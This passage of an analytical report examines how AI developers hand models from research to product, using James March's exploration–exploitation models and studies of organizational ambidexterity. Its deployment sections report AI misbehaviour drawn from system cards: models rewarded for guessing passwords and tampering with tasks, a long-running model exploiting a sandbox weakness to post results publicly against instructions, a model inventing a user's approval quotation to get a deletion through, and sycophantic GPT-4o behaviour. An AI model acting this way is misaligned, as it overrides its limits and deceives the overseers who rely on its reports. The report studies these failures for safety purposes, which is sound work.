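# Organizational ambidexterity and the boundary between research and product at AI developers

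## How an AI model moves from experiment to product

Organizational ambidexterity is an organization's ability to look for new things and to make good use of what it already knows, either at the same time or by alternating between them effectively. Management scholars, following a distinction James March drew in 1991, call the first activity exploration and the second exploitation. Companies that develop artificial intelligence do both with the same model. At OpenAI or Anthropic, researchers experiment on a large AI model whose behavior they only partly understand, and the company then sells that model to the public while the research continues.

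Hazards can remain when a model moves from experiment to product. A hazard is a property of a model or its setting that could cause harm, even if it has not yet done so. The people who first notice a hazard may not be the ones who later have to act on it.

This section follows an imaginary large language model called Heron. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers divide the work on such a model at different points and give the parts different names. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, broadly defines a stage as any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. Evaluation and release do not change the model, so they are not stages under this definition, but the model passes from one group to another at those points.

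### Building the model

Heron starts as a series of small experiments. Full-scale training takes so much computing that researchers first settle the main choices on much smaller models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete record of this work for a family of six models. The team fitted a rule that relates a model's size to its learning rate, which governs how much each correction changes the model. It chose its mix of training text by predicting how each mix would score at full size. At this stage, almost everyone working on Heron is a researcher. They are looking for a recipe that works, and they pass it on with the logs of their runs.

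Pretraining applies the recipe at full scale. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web, computer code, mathematics and scientific literature. The largest K2 model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens, then from about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material. Infrastructure engineers join the researchers at this stage, mainly to keep a very expensive run from failing. During the run, the software saves copies of the model called checkpoints, and the K2 Team released 380 of them. Security staff have to protect checkpoints that aren't public, since anyone who copies the file has the model. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, and restricts access to them.

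Some of the paperwork from this stage still applies after the first release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, covers Astra and every later release in the model's lifecycle.

A freshly pretrained Heron can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training improves it, in an order that OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. For tasks that require actions,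 the model often trains in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged them into one model in a few minutes.

Far more people now work on Heron. Engineers build practice tasks, contract workers compare answers, and product managers ask for particular skills. Safety and policy staff write a document describing how the model should behave, like OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. All of these people can be pleased with a rising score and still miss a fault in the model.

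Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such fault, found while training the two models. Some practice tasks opened on a login screen for which the model had no password, and training inadvertently rewarded attempts to guess one. Staff had tested the tasks beforehand, but on older models that could not find certain tricks, and they had not retested old tasks after improving their checks. When they built a separate test for the behavior, every Claude model in production tried to get past the login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious tampering in about a fifth of its runs. Anthropic then withdrew around half of its computer-use tasks from future training until they could be repaired. This helps later models, but the finished Mythos 5.1 still had the habit, so anyone who deploys it where it may encounter a login screen needs to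 know about it.

### Testing it and using it in-house

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and evaluators run evaluations on Heron from pretraining onward. Anthropic tests checkpoints throughout training and bases its final risk judgment on the "production release candidate", the version it means to ship, and the trend leading up to it. For some tests it uses a variant without trained refusals, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have answered a dangerous question. Red teamers, both staff and outsiders, try to provoke harmful behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, because each method has gaps.

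Evaluators and safety staff want an accurate picture of Heron at its worst, while product managers want to know whether it is ready. Both groups read the same results, so it matters which results can stop a launch. A release gate is a decision point where a model must meet stated conditions before it goes further. In early 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. When a developer releases a model, it publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

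The model under test often differs from the product. A released model is surrounded by production safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, system prompts that give standing instructions, and monitors. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on Astra without these safeguards to see how the model behaves on its own. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its responses. Part of Heron's safety therefore depends on safeguards outside the checkpoint. An internal team that uses only the checkpoint has less protection than a paying customer.

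Teams at the company use Heron in their own work before customers see it. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Many of these users had no part in training the model and want a better tool. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credited the new models with helping its engineers, during prerelease testing, to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

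Internal use also exposes behavior that the evaluations missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had released for limited internal use. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions suggested a public code site. The model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on the public site. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows the whole task, and then restored limited access.

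Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in under 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Internal deployment adds incident records like these, and the tests that staff build from them, to Heron's file.

### Release and updates

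Only a few outside users get Heron at first. In June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, and published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed thirteen days later. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that Astra went to selected organizations first and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. For a change to an existing product, the limited release is often an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. By this stage, product engineers have taken the lead. They care about speed, cost, reliability and whether people like the product, and they track thumbs-up counts and usage patterns.

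One trained model can become two products at general release. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, whose title at Anthropic covers both research and product (head of product management, research and labs), told Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had put Fable 5 through internal evaluations and both internal and external adversarial testing.

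Safeguards like this need their own tests. Anthropic found that the later Fable 5.1, with fallback to other models switched on, measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Developers continue to change a model after its release. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and each involved fresh post-training. Developers also revise a model's documentation. OpenAI revised the Astra system card on three days in the month of its release, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on two other models and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

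### Why the sequence is a loop

User activity on Heron feeds into the next round of training. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal to GPT-4o's training that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

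Developers also use user data to test models. OpenAI built one of Astra's main safety evaluations from difficult real-world conversations, choosing cases that its existing models had not yet handled well.

Developers also use existing models to help build and evaluate new ones. About 10 trillion tokens in the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic, and Anthropic trains partly on text generated by other models. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to flag cheating. It then used Claude Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Models can review far more material than people can, but using them this way can also pass on a bias. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, so a developer that used it as a grader would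 carry that leniency into its next evaluations.

People rely on Heron for real work before it becomes a product, and it remains a research instrument afterward, so no single date separates its research use from its practical use.

### Two sets of working rules

Exploratory norms are the working rules of research, under which teams try things quickly, tolerate failure, change the setup freely and decide locally. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model illustrates them. When reinforcement learning on mathematics made its training collapse, the team continued with alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. A failed run on a model that size uses some computing time and teaches the team something, so review by a committee would only have slowed the work.

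Operational safety discipline is a set of rules for hazardous operations that require known configurations, monitoring, mandatory escalation, and named people who can stop the work. OpenAI applied rules of this kind to Astra inside the company. Staff could use the model widely as a coding agent only after a period of restricted use and after it had passed alignment evaluations. OpenAI monitored all work in which the model used tools, and the monitoring paged people who could halt a job. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new requirements until it did. Each of these measures takes time, and a researcher with a harmless small model would have good reason to resent them.

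Few people would run a product with hundreds of millions of users under research rules, or a small experiment under operational ones. The dispute is over when, between those two points, operational rules should take over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, where the company contains models in sandboxes, internal deployment, where it tests and closely monitors them, and external deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would extend operational discipline deep into work that researchers have treated as their own territory.

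The other question is how knowledge of a hazard gets lost between the people who have it and the people who decide whether to launch. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, it was already researching emotional reliance, and some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the research was not yet part of the launch process, and OpenAI gave more weight to good A/B results than to the testers' doubts.

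## March's distinction between exploration and exploitation

The testers who doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o were relying on an impression, while OpenAI's A/B tests produced numbers. James March, who taught at Stanford's business school, gave a general reason why organizations come to favor work with quick, definite results. His article, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), is about how organizations learn from experience.

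March defined both terms by listing activities. Exploration includes search, variation, risk taking, experimentation, play and discovery. Exploitation includes refinement, production, efficiency, selection and execution. March used "exploitation" in the neutral sense of a company putting what it knows to use. An AI developer explores when its researchers try an untested way of training a model, and it exploits when its engineers make a finished model cheaper to run.

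Organizations need both exploration and exploitation. A company that only explores pays for many experiments but develops few of the results far enough to benefit from them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method. Exploration and exploitation compete for the same money and staff, and at an AI developer for the same computer chips. Managers decide part of the division openly, in budgets. March pointed out that targets, incentives and rules about when to look for something new implicitly determine the rest. For example, a rule about which test results can block a launch affects the division because staff will put more work into those tests.

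### Why experience favors exploitation

The returns from exploitation are more certain than those from exploration, arrive sooner, and appear closer to the people who did the work. An engineer who cuts the cost of running a model can see the saving in the next month's bill. A researcher who studies why models deceive may find nothing for two years, and a useful finding may help another team or another company. A company that learns from its results will therefore learn more about exploitation than about exploration, and learn it faster.

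The advantage then grows by itself, because success at an activity encourages people to do more of it, practice makes them better at it, and the next success becomes more likely. In time a company can become so good at an inferior method that a superior one it has hardly tried looks worse. This can happen without any manager deciding against exploration. March concluded that organizations that adapt to experience tend to do well at first but can harm themselves in the long run.

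OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this account, since the company weighed quick results from users in its decision but not yet the slower research on emotional reliance. One case cannot confirm a theory, and the update also had technical causes.

### The mutual-learning model

March built a small computer simulation to show how an organization can stop learning while everyone in it behaves sensibly. Reality in the simulation has 30 dimensions, each with a value of 1 or −1, like 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. Each of the organization's 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) on every question. The organization also has a code, the official beliefs contained in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start the code is 0 on every question and the members' beliefs are random.

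In each round, if the code has an answer to a question and a member disagrees with it, the member switches to the code's answer with probability p1, which March called the socialization rate. The simulation also finds the majority view on each question among the members who are right on more questions than the code. If that majority disagrees with the code, the code keeps its old answer with probability (1 − p2)^k, where k is the size of the majority's lead and p2, the second learning rate, governs how readily the code changes. With p2 = 0.5 and a lead of three members, the code keeps its old answer one time in eight.

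Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code adopts the beliefs, including the mistaken ones, of members who are right more often, and the other members then adopt the code's beliefs. March ran each setting 80 times. As long as the membership and the world stayed the same, every run moved toward a state in which the members and the code agreed on everything and learning stopped, whether or not their beliefs were right.

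Organizations ended up with more knowledge when they socialized members slowly. A member usually gains by adopting the code quickly, since the code is right more often than the average member. But the code can improve only through people who disagree with it, and fast socialization converts them before their better answers have spread to the code. The organization learned most when members adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly. When members adopted it quickly, a code that changed more slowly gave better results.

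A simpler version shows the mechanism in one line of algebra. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced reality to one question and considered an organization in which the code is wrong and exactly one member is right. In each round the code picks up the right answer with probability q. If it does not, the lone member gives in with probability p, and the right answer is gone for good. If neither happens, the next round begins from the same position. The right answer therefore prevails with probability

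q / (q + p(1 − q)) = q / (p + q − pq).

When q, which measures how readily the organization's rules change, is 0.5, the whole organization ends up right about 91% of the time if the member gives in slowly (p = 0.1), but only about 53% of the time if the member gives in quickly (p = 0.9). The number of colleagues makes no difference. If the lone member is a tester with a well-founded doubt about a model, the outcome depends on how long the tester keeps raising it and how readily the company's rules change in response.

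In Jo's formula, a code that changes faster always helps, unlike fast socialization in March's model. This is probably because, with a single question, anyone who knows better than the code must be right. March's code also picks up the mistakes of people who are better informed overall.

March then mixed fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow ones (p1 = 0.1). For any average learning rate, the mixed organization ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at that rate. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast learners gained most from it. The right mix is therefore hard to reach by individual choice, because nobody has a personal reason to be slow while others are fast.

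Turnover can also preserve disagreement. March gave each member a probability p3 of being replaced in each round by a newcomer with random beliefs. Moderate turnover improved the code when socialization was fast, but turnover only did harm when socialization was slow. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because some of what they knew was not yet in the code, whereas the veterans' knowledge already was.

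Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each of the 30 answers a 2% chance of flipping in every round (p4 = 0.02) and set both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover (p3 = 0), the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to chance level. Once everyone agreed, the code could learn nothing new from them, and the shared answers gradually went out of date. With p3 = 0.1, which replaces about five of the 50 members per round, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge. March added that a company will lose much of this benefit if it hires people who already share its views.

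Agreement of this kind contributed to the fault in Anthropic's login tasks, which staff had approved using older models and not retested. Because each new model can do things its predecessor could not, a test that everyone agrees is sound may not stay sound for long.

### What replications and later models found

March's published description of his simulation was incomplete. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating Agent-Based Models*, tried to rebuild the simulation without looking at the original program. As Chanda (2021) recounts in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, they could not reproduce March's graphs from the text. They then obtained the program from March and found three features that the article either left out or contradicted. Removing those features made March's findings stronger.

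The advice to socialize people slowly does not always hold. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the simulation after March shared the original code. The best level of turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. Fast socialization became an advantage once turnover passed about 3% per round in the stable world, or 10% in the changing one. A company that constantly takes in new people already has plenty of different opinions and needs to teach the newcomers what it knows. Fast-growing AI developers may well be in this position.

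March's result also depends on what members know at the start. In his model, they begin with about a third of their beliefs right, a third wrong and a third blank. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, lowered the share of correct beliefs and found that more exploitation then led to more knowledge, reversing March's result. They also rejected a common reading of March, that performance must peak at some middle point between the two activities. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that disagreement helps only when some of those who disagree are right. If so, slow socialization would do little for a company whose staff nearly all misunderstand a new hazard.

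Rodan also let members experiment by changing a belief at random. One version allowed this on any question, and another only on questions where the code had no answer. The second rule ended nearly all experiments, allowing about one attempt in 150 when socialization was fast and the world was stable. In a changing world, only unrestricted experimentation kept the organization learning. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it looked for faults only where it already admits that it is uncertain.

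A faster-changing world does not always call for more exploration, because change also shortens the useful life of new knowledge, as Posen and Levinthal (2012) observed in *Chasing a Moving Target*. Their model concerns a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown odds. According to the summary by Chanda and colleagues, an even split between exploring and exploiting did best when the odds were stable, and heavy turbulence favored exploitation. This is compatible with March's result, which compares some turnover with none. An organization with no variety cannot adapt, but beyond that point more variety may not bring enough benefit to justify it. In Jo's equations, the best turnover rate rises with turbulence, but the knowledge achieved at that rate still tends to fall.

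In all of these simulations, the program can also identify which members are right more often than the code, whereas a real company has to guess. Rodan tested what happens when an organization chooses some of its influential members by seniority instead of performance. In a stable world, learning fell only slightly, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code, but an organization that went by seniority alone could not learn at all. In a changing world, learning fell steadily as seniority counted for more. OpenAI had to make the same kind of guess when it chose between its testers and its A/B results.

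A whole industry can lose variety in the way that March's organization does. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, modeled companies that learn from a common source, such as generative AI. The common source can improve what each company does now but leave fewer distinct approaches that could lead to later discoveries. Diversity fell quickly when companies copied the leaders, and more of it survived when they drew on a shared stock of practices but judged for themselves which to adopt. The finding matters for AI developers because they increasingly use models to write training data and grade other models, and a shared blind spot could spread in the same way. Like the other results here, it comes from a model of organizations and has not been tested against the records of real companies.

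### Competing for first place

March's second model concerns competition with rivals, and it gives a reason to explore that the first model lacks. In this model, a company's performance on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution. The mean is the company's average performance, and the standard deviation measures how much its results vary. The company faces N rivals, whose results are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

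If the company scores y, the probability that any one rival scores lower is Φ(y), the share of the rivals' bell curve that lies below y. The probability that all N rivals score lower is Φ(y)^N. Averaging over the company's own possible scores, Y, gives its chance of finishing first:

P* = E[Φ(Y)^N].

A company identical to its N rivals has a 1/(N + 1) chance of finishing first. March used simulations to find which combinations of average and variability do better than that. The example below is this report's own calculation, not March's. It compares an identical company with a steadier one that is better on average (mean +0.3, standard deviation 0.5) and a more variable one that is worse on average (mean −0.3, standard deviation 1.5).

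| Company | Beats a single rival | First in a field of five | First in a field of ten | Last in a field of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to its rivals | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Better and steadier | about 61% | about 20% | about 6% | under 1% |
| Worse and more variable | about 43% | about 21% | about 13% | about 23% |

Against nine rivals, the worse company is about twice as likely to win as the better one. The best of nine such rivals scores about 1.5 on average. The steadier company reaches that score less than 1% of the time, because it lies 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. For the variable company the distance is only 1.2 standard deviations, and it gets there about 12% of the time. (Both companies can also win with lower scores when the rivals do badly.)

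With one rival the order reverses, and the steadier company is more likely to win. The chance of winning is then Φ(m/√(1 + s²)), where m is the company's mean and s its standard deviation, so a mean above zero always gives better than even odds. With the same figures, the steadier company is still ahead in a field of four, by about 28% to 25%, and narrowly behind in a field of five. Which company leads therefore depends heavily on the number of serious competitors. It also depends on the assumption that their results are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers that hire from one another and use similar methods.

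Companies can also choose how much to gamble. March expected weaker competitors to accept a lower average in return for a better chance of an exceptional result, which would force stronger ones to do the same. Exceptional results, those in the right-hand tail of the distribution, would then decide the competition, and average performance would cease to matter. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), a mathematical study of how to set the prizes, proves that giving everything to the winner maximizes the expected performance of the top-ranked player, even when continued gambling lowers performance on average. An investor who cares only about the best model could reasonably want such a contest, but someone who has to live with all the models might not.

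There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results supported neither of the main preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

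In a further analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, as March's argument would suggest, but this result is weaker because its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. The unsafe option also made players faster on average, so the experiment did not test gambling on variability alone, and any setback affected the player who had taken the risk.

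March thought competition of this kind counteracts the tendency toward exploitation, because it rewards companies for trying something new. But it rewards only exploration that might put them ahead, such as work on a new training method. A study whose most likely result is that the next model should ship later almost certainly won't put them ahead, so a developer can explore a great deal and still neglect the exploration that would reveal hazards.

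### Why exploitation is not the same as safety

There is some truth in equating March's exploration with risky research and his exploitation with safe products. March noted that results become more reliable as people standardize their work and master their techniques. Operational safety discipline also depends on known configurations and practiced procedures, which is why high-reliability theorists, who study organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, pay so much attention to them.

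Exploitation can also make a product more reliable at the wrong thing. Training GPT-4o on users' ratings was exploitation because it refined the model using quick feedback, and it helped make the model more prone to flattery. Ordinary efficiency can do similar damage. If a product team shortens a round of testing, or removes a slow classifier so that answers arrive sooner, costs fall at once, but the loss of protection may not show for months. By March's reasoning, the company will learn more easily that the change cut costs than that it reduced protection.

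Red-teaming is exploration that serves operations. Red teamers try unusual things, most of which lead nowhere, to find failures that nobody has thought of and that standard tests would miss. When they find one, other staff can turn it into a fixed evaluation and run it on every later model, which is exploitation. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. If a company cut its exploratory work in the name of safety, its tests would still catch old problems but would soon miss new ones.

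Alignment research, which seeks ways to make models reliably act as their developers intend, is exploratory for the same reasons as other basic research. Its results are uncertain and slow, and often benefit people outside the team that funded them. It is therefore vulnerable to the neglect March described, even when it is called "safety work". Exploration can also be harmless, as in the failed training run on the smallest *K2-Horizon* model.

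Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these activities in an economic model that divides a developer's computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In the illustrative baseline, these receive 45%, 50% and 5% respectively. More computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses, and March's distinction doesn't determine which. Gan also separates the danger of having a capable model in use from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties, and assumes that the two contribute equally at full speed. The even split is a guess, but the model does allow for danger from both products and research.

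Poor competitive performance and harm to outsiders are also different kinds of bad result. The left-hand tail in March's second model represents poor competitive performance. The variable company in the example finishes last about 23% of the time, and its owners and staff bear most of that loss. A harmful AI model could lead on every measure that customers care about and also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. It would then fall in March's right-hand tail, and the calculation would not include the hospital's loss.

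March wrote that what is good for an organization may be bad for the larger society, but neither of the two models includes such harm. Gan's model includes some of it. Each developer counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds, which is a third when there are three developers. In the calibrated scenario, three competing developers pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and are not forecasts. The common rule still does not account for losses to anyone except the developers, so the public might reasonably want an even slower pace.

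Research on March's ideas provides limited evidence about safety because most of it studies what benefits the company. *Revisiting James March (1991)* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 3,949 articles that cited March and found that scholars had mostly applied "exploration" and "exploitation" to innovation and company performance. Few had extended his simulation, and words such as "risk-taking", "play" and "discovery" had become rare. Most studies examine whether a company does better when it combines exploration and exploitation in separate units, within each person's working day or by turns. But a company may do very well this way while people outside it are harmed by hazards it missed.

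## Organizational ambidexterity and the evidence for it

March explained why organizations drift toward exploitation but gave managers little help in designing a company that resists it. Other scholars have proposed three designs. In sequential ambidexterity, a company alternates between periods of exploration and exploitation. In structural ambidexterity, it assigns the two to separate units, and in contextual ambidexterity, each employee divides their time between them.

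### Alternating between exploration and exploitation

The sequential idea is older than March's article. Robert Duncan proposed it in a 1976 chapter. Hill (2023), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, credits that chapter with first applying the word "ambidextrous" to organizations. Duncan observed that people on an innovation project work best with few formal rules and little central control while they are looking for ideas, but need more of both once they have to put an idea into practice. He therefore advised organizations to keep two structures and switch from the looser to the tighter one as a project advanced.

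The project itself, along with any staff who stay on it, links the two periods. The scheme is most likely to fail at the switch between them. A team that has worked informally for a year may continue to do so after management changes the rules, and imposing strict rules too early will end experiments that were still worth running. The scheme also requires one period to end before the next begins, which doesn't happen when a developer keeps experimenting on a model like Heron while selling it.

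Duncan allowed the switch to happen either inside a unit or between units, so the line between sequential and structural ambidexterity isn't sharp.

### Separate units under a shared senior team

In 1996 Tushman and O'Reilly used the term "ambidextrous" for companies that pursue incremental and discontinuous innovation at the same time. Discontinuous innovation is change radical enough to make existing products obsolete, as digital photography did to film. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes the structural design more fully. The exploratory unit has its own staff, procedures and culture, but its head answers to the same senior team that runs the existing business. Separation protects the new unit from the habits of the existing business and lets established staff concentrate on current customers. The senior team moves money, people and expertise between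 the units and settles their disputes.

The contact-lens maker Ciba Vision is one of their two main examples. In 1991 its president, Glenn Bradley, canceled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and put the whole corporate research budget into six projects that were more radical. The new units had their own research, finance and marketing staff, and one of them was in Germany, far from the Atlanta headquarters. But all the project leaders sat in on Bradley's executive meetings and reported to a single vice president who knew the old business well. Managers' rewards depended mainly on the results of the whole company. Ten years later annual sales had risen from about $300 million to more than $1 billion.

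A company that merely owns a research lab has a separate unit without a connection to the rest of the business. *USA Today* had this problem after 1995, when it set up an online news service on a different floor from the newspaper, with outside staff and freedom to run itself. Other executives saw the service as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and began to lose good people. Its head was already on the executive team, which suggests that membership alone isn't enough to connect two units.

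From 1999 *USA Today*'s publisher, Tom Curley, kept the online service separate but had the heads of the newspaper, the website and a new television operation meet every day to share stories. Executives received a common bonus instead of one tied to their own unit, and print reporters learned to broadcast. Before these changes the website had grown slowly and made only a small profit. When other newspapers' profits plunged during the Internet collapse, *USA Today* made $60 million, partly from the website's revenue.

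*Organizational Ambidexterity in Action* (2011), based on interviews and case studies in thirteen organizations, likewise attributed success to both the design of the units and the way the senior team worked.

Isolation is the typical failure of structural ambidexterity, but separate units may also duplicate each other's work. Morale can also fall in an established business if its staff believe management values it only for its cash.

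### Leaving the choice to each employee

Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw thought that separation left too much of the company unable to adapt, so they proposed contextual ambidexterity in *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004). An earlier version of the study, *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2002), explains the idea through an employee who has to choose between an existing customer, whose orders will meet this month's quota, and a new one with slightly different needs. No manager can make every such choice in advance, so the employee has to decide.

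Managers influence these choices through what Gibson and Birkinshaw called the organization's context, which they thought should combine discipline, stretch (ambitious goals), support and trust. Each person does both kinds of work, so the context has to make both seem worthwhile. Workers at NUMMI, a car plant in California, had already done something similar. They used standard procedures for creative tasks and moved between routine and non-routine jobs, sometimes within a single day.

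Contextual ambidexterity often fails because people aren't sure what their job is and put work with deadlines first. This is the same bias toward exploitation that March described, but in how individuals spend their time. The context can also be unbalanced. Discipline and stretch exhaust people if there is no support and trust, while support and trust alone produce a pleasant workplace where little gets done.

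### What the main studies found

O'Reilly and Tushman's best-known evidence is a comparison of 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. Fifteen attempts used the structural design, seven took place inside ordinary departments, nine in cross-functional teams outside the usual chain of command, and four in independent units outside the organization and its management hierarchy. More than 90% of the attempts that used the structural design reached their goals, compared with a quarter of those in ordinary departments and none of the rest. The existing business nearly always held steady or improved under the structural design but often declined under the others.

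Chance is a poor explanation for so large a gap. The percentages fit best with 14 successes out of 15 for the structural design and 2 out of 20 for everything else. If someone shuffled those 16 successes among the 35 projects at random, a gap that large would appear less than once in a million tries. (The projects weren't fully independent, since some came from the same business unit.)

Selection is a better explanation, because the companies chose their own structures. A senior team that builds, funds and protects a separate unit probably cares more about the project than one that hands it to a cross-functional team. That commitment might have made the project succeed under any structure.

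Eight projects switched from another design to the structural one, which gives a fairer comparison because the project stayed the same. Seven of them improved substantially. Three moved in the opposite direction, and two of those became much worse. But companies tend to reorganize projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway.

O'Reilly and Tushman also reported that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the new product was meant to replace an existing one directly. A new AI model usually replaces the developer's previous model, so their main result may not apply to much of what AI developers do.

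Gibson and Birkinshaw's study was larger and relied on questionnaires. The 2002 version covers 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies, and the published version covers 4,195 people, also in 41 units. Respondents rated their unit's alignment, meaning how well its activities served the same goals, and its adaptability, meaning how quickly it could change. The researchers then sorted the units into four groups and compared the groups' performance on a seven-point scale.

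| Group | Units in the original analysis | Performance when senior staff rated everything | Performance when junior staff rated alignment and adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| Adaptive | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Moderately ambidextrous | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Highly ambidextrous | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

In the original analysis, the same senior and middle managers rated both ambidexterity and performance, and a manager who is proud of a unit may rate it highly on everything. Gibson and Birkinshaw repeated the analysis using junior staff's ratings of alignment and adaptability. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.7, and the two ambidextrous groups no longer differed significantly. Some of the original gap may have come from managers' pride in their units. Junior staff may also know less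 about how a whole unit works, which would make a real difference between units harder to detect.

The performance scale raises a similar doubt. Its items covered whether the organization satisfied its customers, but also whether it encouraged respondents to do their best work, which is closer to morale. To check the scale, Gibson and Birkinshaw compared each company's average rating with its financial results relative to similar companies, and found a correlation of 0.75. That is reassuring but imprecise, because with only ten companies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

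Three of the five highly ambidextrous units belonged to one French automotive engineering company, and most of the aligned units also came from a single company. Adding units from other companies to the aligned group made little difference to the results, but five units are a small sample for drawing conclusions about highly ambidextrous units.

He and Wong's 2004 survey, *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, used a more concrete outcome, sales growth. Among 206 manufacturing companies, sales grew faster where strategies of explorative and exploitative innovation were strong in combination, and more slowly where one outweighed the other. Researchers test these effects separately, multiplying a company's two scores to measure the combination and taking the difference between them to measure imbalance. A company that scores 2 on both is as balanced as one that scores 6 on both, but their products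 are 4 and 36. "Ambidextrous" can therefore mean either evenly divided or good at both, and a mediocre company can easily be evenly divided.

### Combining the results

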